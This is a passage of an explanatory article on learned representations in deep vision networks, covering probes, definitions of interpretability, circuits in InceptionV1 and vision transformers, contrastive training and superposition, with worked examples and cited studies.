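# Learned features in deep vision networks and whether they can be made interpretable

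## What a learned representation is and what it means to interpret one

A deep vision network processes an image in stages called layers, each of which computes its output from the output of the previous layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the details of these computations by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights, example by example, until the network does some task well. The trained network converts each image into a long list of numbers, which is its learned representation of that image. This list can support recognition, image search and image generation, but its individual entries seldom mean anything to a person.

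In *Representation Learning*, an early survey of the field, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) judged a representation largely by how much easier it makes extracting useful information when building a classifier or another predictor. They also wanted learning algorithms to separate the factors of variation in a set of images, meaning the underlying variables that generated them, such as an object's position or colour. Learned representations became useful for prediction within a few years, but separating the factors has been much harder.

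### From an image to a point in latent space

AlexNet is a convenient example because it is small by present standards. Krizhevsky and colleagues presented it in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, which people had labelled by category. A photograph of an elephant, scaled and cropped to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, enters the network as 150,528 numbers. The first layer outputs 290,400 numbers and the fifth outputs 43,264. The next two layers output 4,096 each, and the last layer turns the final 4,096 into 1,000 probabilities, one for each category.

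The 4,096 numbers just before the output are the network's activation vector for the elephant at that layer. Every layer has its own activation vector, and the part of the network that computes the vector being studied is called the encoder. The vectors a layer can produce make up its latent space, which here has 4,096 dimensions, and each image is a single point in it.

Distances in this space reflect what the images show. For each of five test images, Krizhevsky and colleagues found the six training images with the nearest activation vectors, using the straight-line distance $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$ between vectors $a$ and $b$. The images retrieved for an elephant showed elephants, and those for a dog showed dogs, in a variety of poses. The retrieved images were generally not close to the test images when compared pixel by pixel.

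Before AlexNet, most vision researchers thought that people had to design features by hand. A programmer decided which properties of an image might matter, such as the directions of edges in a small region, and wrote code to measure them. This took a great deal of labour, but the programmer knew what each number measured. On the 2010 ImageNet competition data, the best published system of this type left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 25.7% of images, and AlexNet did so for 17.0%. (The older systems were not entirely hand-designed, since they also fitted statistical models to those measurements.) In a later prologue to the paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference had once rejected a neural network paper because such a network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers' complaint about insight still stands, although they were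 wrong about which approach would win.

A unit is one coordinate of an activation vector. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether in one unit, in a direction that combines many units, or in some other pattern. A concept is a property that people can recognise and usually name, such as "striped" or "wheel". Occasionally the three coincide. For example, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit in an object classifier that detects bicycle wheels. Often they do not coincide, and Bengio and colleagues give one reason why a network might spread information across units. If each unit stands for one category, N units can distinguish N categories, whereas combinations of N on-off units can distinguish up to 2^N inputs. A network can also store more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

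### Kinds of network and kinds of training

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means it slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. Its first layer has 96 kernels, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. Each kernel produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. In work on convolutional networks, "unit" usually means a whole channel. The convolutional design assumes that pixels are most strongly related to those nearby and that a pattern useful to detect in one part of an image is also useful to detect in others.

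*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) dropped most of these assumptions. Its vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels for an image of 224 by 224. A linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" size), and the network adds a learned code for the patch's position. In the layers that follow, an operation called attention updates each patch's activation vector with information from all the others. The network also has one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final state represents the whole image. The vision transformer fell a few percentage points behind convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but it matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million.

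An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a code $f(x)$, usually much shorter than the image, and the decoder $g$ rebuilds the image from the code. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $g(f(x))$. Because the decoder accepts any code, a person can change one coordinate and see how the rebuilt image changes. This makes autoencoders well suited to testing methods meant to give each factor its own coordinate.

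The training signal matters at least as much as the architecture. AlexNet learned from labels, with training raising the probability it assigned to the category a person had chosen for each image. Autoencoders learn by reconstructing their input, which requires no labels. The masked autoencoder (MAE), a more recent variant for vision transformers, hides some patches of an image and learns to restore their pixels.

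A third signal comes from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet to train OpenAI's CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Each training step takes N pairs (32,768 in practice) and computes the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, for all N² combinations of an image with a text. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones, which places images and texts in a shared latent space. A user can then classify a picture without further training by encoding the names of the candidate classes and picking the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, this way without using any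 of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 had trained. SigLIP, a later relative, uses a different matching loss, and Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, add caption writing and objectives that use images alone.

Captions leave out much of what an image contains, as Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, point out. They trained their network by self-supervision, in which the images themselves supply the target. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image. Each copy turns its class token into a probability distribution over a large set of learned prototypes, and training minimises

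$$-\sum p_t \log p_s ,$$

where $p_t$ comes from the teacher and $p_s$ from the student. Only the student learns directly; the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. In a second task the student lacks some of the patches and has to match the teacher's outputs for them. The training set held 142 million images. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, enlarged the model to 7 billion parameters and corrected a fault that had appeared at scale, where the patch vectors grew worse during long training even as the network as a whole improved. With clean patch vectors, a researcher can pick one patch and map its similarity to all the others, and related parts of the scene stand out.

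CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are foundation models, large networks trained on broad data for many uses. Oquab and colleagues froze several such networks and classified ImageNet images from the networks' activation vectors. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the closest training images in latent space, and a linear classifier, which learns a weighted sum of the coordinates for each category.

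| Network | Training signal | Training data | Nearest neighbour | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (ViT-Huge) | reconstruction | ImageNet | 49.4% | 76.6% |
| DINO (ViT-Small) | self-supervision | ImageNet | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| CLIP (ViT-Large) | image-text matching | 400 million pairs | 79.8% | 84.3% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-giant) | self-supervision | 142 million images | 83.5% | 86.5% |

These networks differ in size and data, so most of the rows do not isolate the effect of the training signal. MAE and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, are a fairer comparison because both learned from ImageNet and MAE scores lower despite being much larger. A linear classifier does nearly as well on MAE as on DINO, but a nearest-neighbour classifier scores 29 points lower on MAE. MAE's vectors evidently hold most of the category information, but other properties dominate the distances between them.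 Whether similar images have nearby vectors therefore depends on how the encoder was trained.

### What a probe shows

The linear classifier in the table is an example of a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activation vectors to test what information they hold. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They take the activation vector $h$ from some layer, leave the network itself untouched, and fit

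$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

to predict a property $y$. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, probes for the ImageNet categories had an error rate of 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last.

The later layers made information about the image easier for a very simple classifier to use. They cannot have added any, because each layer works only from the output of the one before. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file written as hexadecimal code. The code contains everything in the picture, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from it. Similarly, an activation vector of 4,096 decimals can be close to ideal for a linear classifier and no more readable to a person than the hexadecimal code.

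A successful probe therefore shows only that a property the researcher chose in advance can be recovered from the vector, not what else the vector contains. The success may not even result from learning, since Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also warns that a network may hold decodable information, left over from earlier processing, that its later layers never use. If a probe fails, the property may be absent or may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

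Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example of this in a vision transformer they had trained to count black squares and rectangles until it made no errors. They fitted probes to its activations, and also copied activation vectors from one image's run into another's to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from object patches only poorly, yet copying one object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image, at the position of that same object, changed the answer from 1 to 2. These results make it unsafe to infer from decodability alone whether a network uses information. However, they come from a single network on an artificial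 task, with 20 sets of images for the copying experiments, so they do not establish how common such mismatches are in CLIP or DINOv2.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Even a feature that the network uses may not be interpretable, and researchers apply that word to at least three different properties.

In work on autoencoders, calling a representation interpretable usually means that each coordinate matches one true factor of variation. Researchers usually test this on images generated by programs. In dSprites, for example, five factors (shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position) completely determine each picture, so a researcher can calculate how closely each coordinate follows one of them. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) raise two objections to such scores in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Computing the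 scores requires knowing the factors, which rules out most real photographs, and to their knowledge nobody had compared the scores with human understanding. They gave people controls for the coordinates and asked them to turn one image into another. On synthetic data, performance on this task distinguished ordinary autoencoders from models built from the true factors, and was more reliable than asking people to guess the value of one hidden coordinate. Matching the factors does seem to help people, at least when there are only five coordinates to learn, but this is an experimental finding that the definition alone does not guarantee.

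Bau and colleagues count a unit as interpretable when it matches an annotated concept. They assembled images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel, and scored each unit by how much the regions that activate it most strongly overlap the marked regions. One of their experiments shows that a layer can become less interpretable in this sense while remaining just as useful to a linear classifier. They multiplied the activation vectors of an AlexNet layer by a random rotation $Q$. A linear classifier with weights $W$ on $h$ has an exact equivalent with weights $WQ^{\top}$ on $Qh$, so the rotation does not change how well a linear classifier can perform. However, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%.

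This definition is limited by its vocabulary. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit scores badly if it responds to something that people understand but the annotators never marked. In their check with human raters, among units that people found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's fifth layer but only 37% in its first, where too few colours and textures had been annotated. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%. Automatic and human labels can also differ without either being plainly wrong. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk", while a person labelled it "horizontal lines".

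Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, argue that *Network Dissection* conflates matching a concept with being interpretable, and they measure interpretability by testing people, without a list of factors or concepts. Participants study images that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps showing where it is active. They then either click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image or describe in words what it represents. Across six vision transformers, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, the study found no significant correlation between participants' scores and the networks' accuracy on standard vision tasks. Six networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result does not support the hope that better networks will become interpretable on their own.

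These properties have to be kept separate because a method can succeed on one and fail on another. For example, a coordinate may follow a true factor that people struggle to recognise from examples, and a feature that people understand immediately may have no corresponding annotated concept. A paper's claim that features are interpretable is hard to assess without knowing whether they were compared with factors, annotations or human judgement.

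## How layers build complex features from simpler ones

An activation vector represents which features are present, but recognising an object also depends on how those features relate to each other. For example, a window suggests a car when it is above a wheel, but not when it is below one. A trained network stores much of this information in the weights between its layers.

### Corners and exclusive-or

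Suppose one unit outputs $h = 1$ when there is a horizontal edge at some position and 0 otherwise, and another outputs $v = 1$ when a vertical edge meets it there. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these outputs, subtracts a threshold and replaces any negative result with zero. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it computes

$$\text{corner} = \max(0,\; h + v - 1.5).$$

One edge alone gives −0.5, which becomes 0, and both edges give 0.5, so the unit fires only at a corner. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would make it fire for either edge. Keeping that lower threshold and changing the weight on $v$ to −1 would make it fire only for a horizontal edge with no vertical one. All three versions of the unit use the same edge detectors and differ only in their weights and threshold, which determine the combination of edges each version detects.

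A single unit of this kind cannot detect every relation between two edges. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one edge is present. The unit must not fire when there are no edges, so its threshold $t$ cannot be negative. It must fire for each edge alone, so $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2t \ge t$, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the unit fire when both edges are present.

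Adding a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) solves the problem. The layer has two units, $a = \max(0, h - v)$ and $b = \max(0, v - h)$, and the answer is their sum.

| $h$ | $v$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each hidden unit detects one edge without the other, so adding their outputs is enough to detect either case. The step that replaces negative numbers with zero is essential, because without it $a + b$ would be $(h - v) + (v - h)$, which is always zero. More generally, a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer.

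### Shared features and separate templates

Each shared on-off feature divides the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary, and an input's region depends on which side of every boundary it falls. The 2^N count from Bengio and colleagues implies that 20 features can distinguish up to 2^20 regions, or about a million. A learner could avoid composition by storing a template for every kind of input and matching each new image to the nearest one, but this scales much worse, because each template covers only one region and the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of regions.

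In a plane, 20 straight lines create at most 211 regions. Reaching the full 2^20, about a million, requires an input space with at least 20 dimensions, and images have far more than that. A more serious limitation is that a classifier with one weight per feature cannot label a million regions independently. Exclusive-or shows that it cannot do this even for four regions.

The counting argument therefore favours shared features only if the world has the right kind of regularity. Bengio and colleagues call such assumptions priors. Their prior of multiple explanatory factors holds that several underlying factors generate the data, and that what a learner finds out about one factor mostly carries over to many settings of the others. If so, a wheel detector trained on red cars in sunlight is also useful for blue lorries at dusk. A template learner would need examples of both, because each of its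 parameters applies to only one neighbourhood of the input space.

A second prior is hierarchy, the assumption that people can define abstract concepts in terms of less abstract ones. Deep networks suit such a world because later features can reuse earlier ones, and the number of paths through a network can grow exponentially with its depth. Parity, which asks whether an odd number of $n$ on-off features are present, shows how much this can save. A deep circuit can chain $n - 1$ exclusive-or modules, each working on the previous result. A shallow circuit in which AND gates feed a single OR gate needs $2^{n-1}$ AND gates, one for every odd pattern. For 20 features that is 19 modules against 524,288 gates. (Threshold units can compute parity with far fewer, so the size of the saving depends on the building blocks.)

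These results show what a circuit can express, but not whether training finds a hierarchy of reusable features. The best way to find out is to examine the weights of a trained network.

### Circuits in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied how layers build complex features from simpler ones in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They call a set of features and the weights that connect them a "circuit".

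The clearest circuit leads from edges to curves. Units in the first layer respond mainly to short oriented edges and colour contrasts. A few layers later, units respond to lines and small curves, and later still to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each of these later units tuned to a particular orientation. According to the article *Curve Detectors*, four consecutive layers contain curve detectors, which become more selective from layer to layer. Detectors in the first two of these layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in the third do not.

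A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one, with one weight for every relative position. When the two detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The later detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at the positions where they would form a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc. The whole pattern of weights rotates to match the later detector's orientation.

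A pattern of weights that looks sensible may still be a poor account of what the unit computes. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account by setting the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. The artificial curve detectors responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is much stronger evidence than a convincing picture of the weights, but it does not explain everything in the circuit. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand, and their grids come from multiplying the weights of two successive layers, which ignores a nonlinear step between them.

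A longer circuit detects dog heads. Over three layers, one pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later unit adds the two and responds to a head facing either way. This is essentially the exclusive-or network from the table, with left and right heads in place of the two edges. Training produced this more structured circuit even though a network could have recognised dogs from eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement. Some more direct connections from parts to heads also bypass the two pathways.

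The car detector is the clearest example of how weights can store a spatial relation. It receives input from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies in the preceding layer. Windows excite it when they appear at the top of the area it covers, and wheels when they appear at the bottom. The fact that windows belong above wheels is stored only in the layout of these weights, not in either input unit. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature across several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, which makes the circuit much harder to follow from there.

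All of these examples come from a single network. Olah and colleagues describe their general claims about circuits as speculative, and their evidence that the same circuits form in other networks as anecdotal.

### How attention relates distant patches

A convolutional unit takes input from only a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, so information from opposite corners of an image may have to pass through many layers before one unit can combine it. Attention removes this restriction. In a vision transformer, learned matrices turn the activation vector $z_i$ of each patch into three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Patch $i$ then receives a weighted average of the values from all patches. Leaving out some rescaling and a final matrix, the update is

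$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. Suppose that a patch showing part of a wheel has a scaled score of 3 with another wheel at the far side of the image, 1 with the bodywork beside it and 0 with the road. If these were the only patches, the weights would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and most of the new information would come from the distant wheel. Distance does not appear in the formula. It can matter only through the position codes added to the patches, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that these hold no information about two-dimensional layout when training begins. The network has to learn every spatial relation from data.

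After each attention step, a small two-layer network, called an MLP, processes each patch separately. It can combine information already in the patch with information attention has just added, just as the hidden layer described above combined two edges. The "Base" vision transformer has 12 pairs of attention and MLP steps, and each attention step has 12 separate sets of attention weights, called heads.

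Because attention multiplies a vector from one patch by a vector from another, it is well suited to detecting relations between patches. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Li, Salehi and colleagues tested whether the patch vectors record which patches belong to the same object. They trained probes on pairs of patches from annotated photographs. A probe that multiplied the two vectors through a learned matrix was right for 90.2% of pairs in DINOv2's "Large" version, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". A probe that only added up weighted coordinates did clearly worse. The best accuracy was 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE, so the architecture alone does not produce this information.

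It is less clear how much the network relies on this information. The correlation between the probe's scores and the attention weights was only about 0.16 to 0.20 in the middle layers that Li and colleagues highlight. When they took the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image, a measure of how well the network's features could outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The drop suggests the information is useful, though they do not claim to have shown that grouping patches into objects causes the better performance.

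The 90% figure also obscures a large dependence on distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that a similar probe correctly joined 97.5% of same-object pairs when the object covered two to four patches, but 61.6% when it covered 64 or more. Object size made little difference when the distance between patches was fixed. The probability of joining two patches fell with distance, then levelled off well above zero. The joining that remained at long range seems to reflect the object's class, because the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Although attention can connect any two patches, these networks seem to learn to group patches mostly by local coherence, with a weaker tendency to link objects of the same class.

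Other relations hold between whole objects, such as whether two objects are the same. This is the exclusive-or problem with the answer reversed. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained vision transformers to make this judgement, using images of two simple objects with 16 possible shapes and 16 possible colours. In CLIP, patches in the first six layers attended mainly to other patches of the same object, and attention from one object to the other peaked at layer 6. On a harder task, judging whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, attention between the pairs peaked later still.

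Lepori and colleagues also edited the activations. In the early layers they could replace the part of a vector that carried an object's colour while leaving its shape alone, and this could change the network's answer from "different" to "same". The comparison still worked for new colour vectors made by adding familiar ones, but it failed for random vectors, so the network had not learned a test of equality that works on any input. However, the two-stage arrangement was missing from a network trained from scratch on the simpler task and from a DINO network trained on the harder one.

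### Tracing whole computations in vision transformers

The method that worked for InceptionV1 does not transfer directly to transformers, because attention weights change with every image and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Recent work therefore replaces parts of the network with an approximation that is easier to interpret. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features from a much larger set. Researchers can trace connections between these features instead of between the original units.

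In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) use a version in which features from each layer help rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. To measure the connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$, they take the dot product of the vector that $s$ writes and the vector that $t$ reads, and multiply it by how often the two features are active together. In CLIP, their circuit for a photograph of a school bus runs from colours and textures, such as "blue" and "grid", through wheels and windows to "working vehicle" and "school bus".

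The connections were tested on 50 ImageNet classes by fixing each class's ten most strongly connected upstream features at their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, whereas fixing randomly chosen features gave 0.66. The drop was smaller in a network trained on labels (0.70 to 0.44) and in DINO (0.76 to 0.62). When the features were ranked without the co-activation term, CLIP's accuracy fell only to 0.48, so large weights alone are a poor guide to which features matter.

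The school bus circuit resembles InceptionV1's car circuit but contains less information. To keep their graphs small, Chen and colleagues add up each feature's connections over all patch positions, so the graphs show that wheels and windows contribute to "school bus" but not where they have to be. They also acknowledge that transcoders capture attention only indirectly, and patches exchange information only through attention. The graphs therefore omit much of how the model relates different parts of the image to each other.

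*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied transcoders to concepts that have no fixed appearance, such as "angry". The study used icons, which depict such ideas through conventional objects like fire. In CLIP, features for colours and shapes contributed most at every depth, but the share from features for objects, abstract ideas and written text grew gradually in later layers. Adding strong noise to the features that carried half of the traced contribution cut the probability of the correct concept to roughly a seventh, while a matched random disturbance had a far smaller effect.

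The individual paths were less orderly than in a simple hierarchy. Features along some paths became steadily closer in meaning to the final concept, while on others the similarity peaked early, stayed flat, or dipped and recovered. Ding and colleagues labeled each feature using only concepts that a language model had marked as present in the icon, so a feature that responds to both red things and circles is labeled "red" when the icon has no circle. This makes a path easier to read but can make its features seem to respond to fewer concepts than they do.

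Two other projects divide up the computation differently. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traces connections between a transformer's own components. It finds circuits for particular classes and circuits through which misleading text in an image changes CLIP's answer. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) isolates a circuit for each concept in an image, including attributes unrelated to the image's class. The broad order from simple to complex also appears without these tracing methods. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels the units of vision transformers layer by layer, and finds colours and patterns in early layers and objects in late ones.

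### From matching images to distances and directions

The relations so far hold between parts of one image. Contrastive training teaches a network relations between images, starting from nothing more than a list of which ones match. A matching pair might be two crops of the same photograph or, in CLIP's case, a photograph and its caption. The encoder turns the members of pair $i$ into vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, scaled to length 1. For such vectors $\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u \cdot v$, so a higher similarity is the same thing as a shorter distance. Training minimises

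$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i \cdot v_j / \tau)} ,$$

where the sum runs over all candidates in the batch and $\tau$ is a small positive number. The fraction is the probability of picking the true match.

Suppose that $\tau = 0.1$ and a crop of a tabby cat has a similarity of 0.8 with another crop of the same photograph, 0.7 with a different cat and 0.1 with a lorry. The probabilities are then about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0007. The derivative of the loss with respect to each similarity is proportional to the probability for a wrong candidate, and to the probability minus 1 for the right one. Training therefore pulls the two crops together about as strongly as it pushes the other cat away, and hardly moves the lorry. Over millions of images, these small adjustments produce graded distances, although the training pairs are marked only as matching or not matching.

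The definition of a match determines what those distances reflect. If the two crops often differ in colour, the encoder can lower its loss by ignoring colour. On its own, the loss pushes the two cats apart. They may still end up fairly close, because the encoder has to place millions of images with a limited number of weights and so reuses the same features for both.

The distance between two images' vectors measures only how much the images differ, but in some latent spaces the direction from one vector to the other also has a recognisable meaning. The best-known demonstration used an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Radford, Metz and Chintala took the input vectors that had produced smiling women, subtracted those for women with neutral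 faces and added those for men with neutral faces. The generator produced smiling men from the result. The same arithmetic on the pixels gave only a blurred overlap of faces.

This works if the vector is roughly a sum of separate contributions. Writing $c$ for what all the faces share, $f$ and $m$ for female and male, and $s$ for the smile,

$$(c + f + s) - (c + f) + (c + m) = c + m + s .$$

If smiling changes the vector differently for men and women, the subtraction yields the women's version of $s$ and the result may look wrong. Real vectors also encode pose, hair and lighting, which do not cancel when one arbitrary face is subtracted from another. Radford, Metz and Chintala found the arithmetic unstable with single examples, so they averaged three for each term. Their evidence was a small set of pictures judged by eye, which shows that such directions can exist in a generator's latent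 space but not how common they are. The smile was a difference between whole vectors of 100 numbers, and the method works equally well whether or not any single number represents smiling.

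## Why single neurons and coordinates rarely match human concepts

Someone inspecting the image generator's input numbers one at a time might never have found the direction for smiling. Units in image classifiers vary more in how well they match human concepts. Bau and colleagues report that people agreed with a written description for 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

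The four main explanations for these mismatches have different consequences for interpretability. If a network stores concepts along directions that do not line up with its units, researchers can hope to find those directions. If it relies on patterns people cannot perceive, or spreads one regularity across many separate mechanisms, finding better directions may not be enough to make it interpretable.

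### Equivalent coordinates

A rotation of the activation vector $h$ makes no difference to a linear readout, such as a final classifier, whose weights $W$ can be adjusted to undo it. The same is true of any invertible matrix $A$:

$$Wh = (WA^{-1})(Ah).$$

If a layer outputs $h$ and a linear readout applies the weights $W$, then for any invertible matrix $A$, a second network whose layer outputs $Ah$ and whose readout has the weights $WA^{-1}$ gives the same answers for every image, because $WA^{-1}Ah = Wh$. A training loss that depends only on the answers is therefore the same for both networks.

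Suppose a layer has two units, one that measures stripes, $s$, and one that measures wheels, $w$. A zebra classifier uses only the first, so $W = (1, 0)$. Let $A$ replace the two units with their sum and difference, $s + w$ and $s - w$. The new readout $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ recovers $s$ exactly, so the classifier works as well as before, but both units now respond to stripes and wheels.

Many training procedures add a penalty on large weights, which can be larger for some choices of $A$ than for others. The penalty is the same for every rotation, though, because rotating the weights leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. CLIP's matching loss also stays the same when the image vectors and text vectors are rotated together, because it depends only on dot products between image and text vectors, and $(Qu) \cdot (Qv) = u \cdot v$ for any rotation $Q$. The loss alone is therefore no reason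 to expect any one coordinate of a CLIP image vector to stand for a concept.

The argument fails when the next step is nonlinear. Most of the networks described so far use ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, which acts on each unit separately. ReLU turns the vector $(3, -1)$ into $(3, 0)$. If the layer instead outputs the sum and difference of the two values, the vector is $(2, 4)$. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so undoing the mixing gives $(3, -1)$ instead of $(3, 0)$. Undoing an invertible mixing after ReLU gives the right result for every input only if the mixing just reorders the units or multiplies them by positive numbers.

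*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer as having a "privileged basis" when something in the architecture makes its axes special. This encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee it. Convolutional units and the hidden units of a transformer's MLPs have a privileged basis, but the running vectors to which a transformer's attention and MLP steps add their results do not. It therefore makes more sense to look for concepts in the single units of InceptionV1 than in the single coordinates of a DINOv2 patch vector.

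### Are units better than random directions?

An early experiment suggested that individual units in convolutional networks are no more interpretable than random directions in activation space. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the held-out images that most activated each unit. They then did the same for random directions, ranking images by the dot product of their activation vectors with a random vector. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than its individual units, holds the semantic information.

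This test was lenient because the few images at the extreme end of any direction are likely to have something in common, and a person can usually find a phrase for it. Szegedy and colleagues compared the rows of images by eye and did not count how often units or random directions failed.

In their rotation experiment, Bau and colleagues tested the same claim by counting how many concepts matched a coordinate. Rotation reduced the number by 80%, and partial rotations showed that it fell further as the rotation increased. If concepts appeared along most directions, rotation would have changed which concepts matched a coordinate but not how many. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, found a significant drop in both of the networks it tested. It also found that the best original unit for a concept usually matched it better than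 the best rotated coordinate did.

The count is better evidence than a visual comparison, and it is consistent with the argument about ReLU, although the experiment did not vary the nonlinearity. Training evidently favours the original axes in these networks. But a random direction is a weak baseline, so a carefully chosen direction might still match a given concept better than any unit does. The experiment also provides little evidence about vectors that lack a privileged basis.

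### More features than units

A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can store more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. When features outnumber units, no rotation or other matrix can give each feature its own coordinate, as one could if mixing were the only problem.

Elhage and colleagues studied it in a network small enough to understand completely. The input $x$ is a list of artificial features, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to restore it:

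$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with a larger weight on the more important features. The column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets.

Consider three features and two units. The network can arrange three directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

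$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5, so each active feature adds −0.5 to the reading for each of the others. With $b = 0$, the network reconstructs its input as follows.

| Features present | $h$ | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
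| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| all three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When a single feature is present, ReLU removes the interference and the network recovers the input perfectly from two numbers. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so the network cannot distinguish this input from an empty one.

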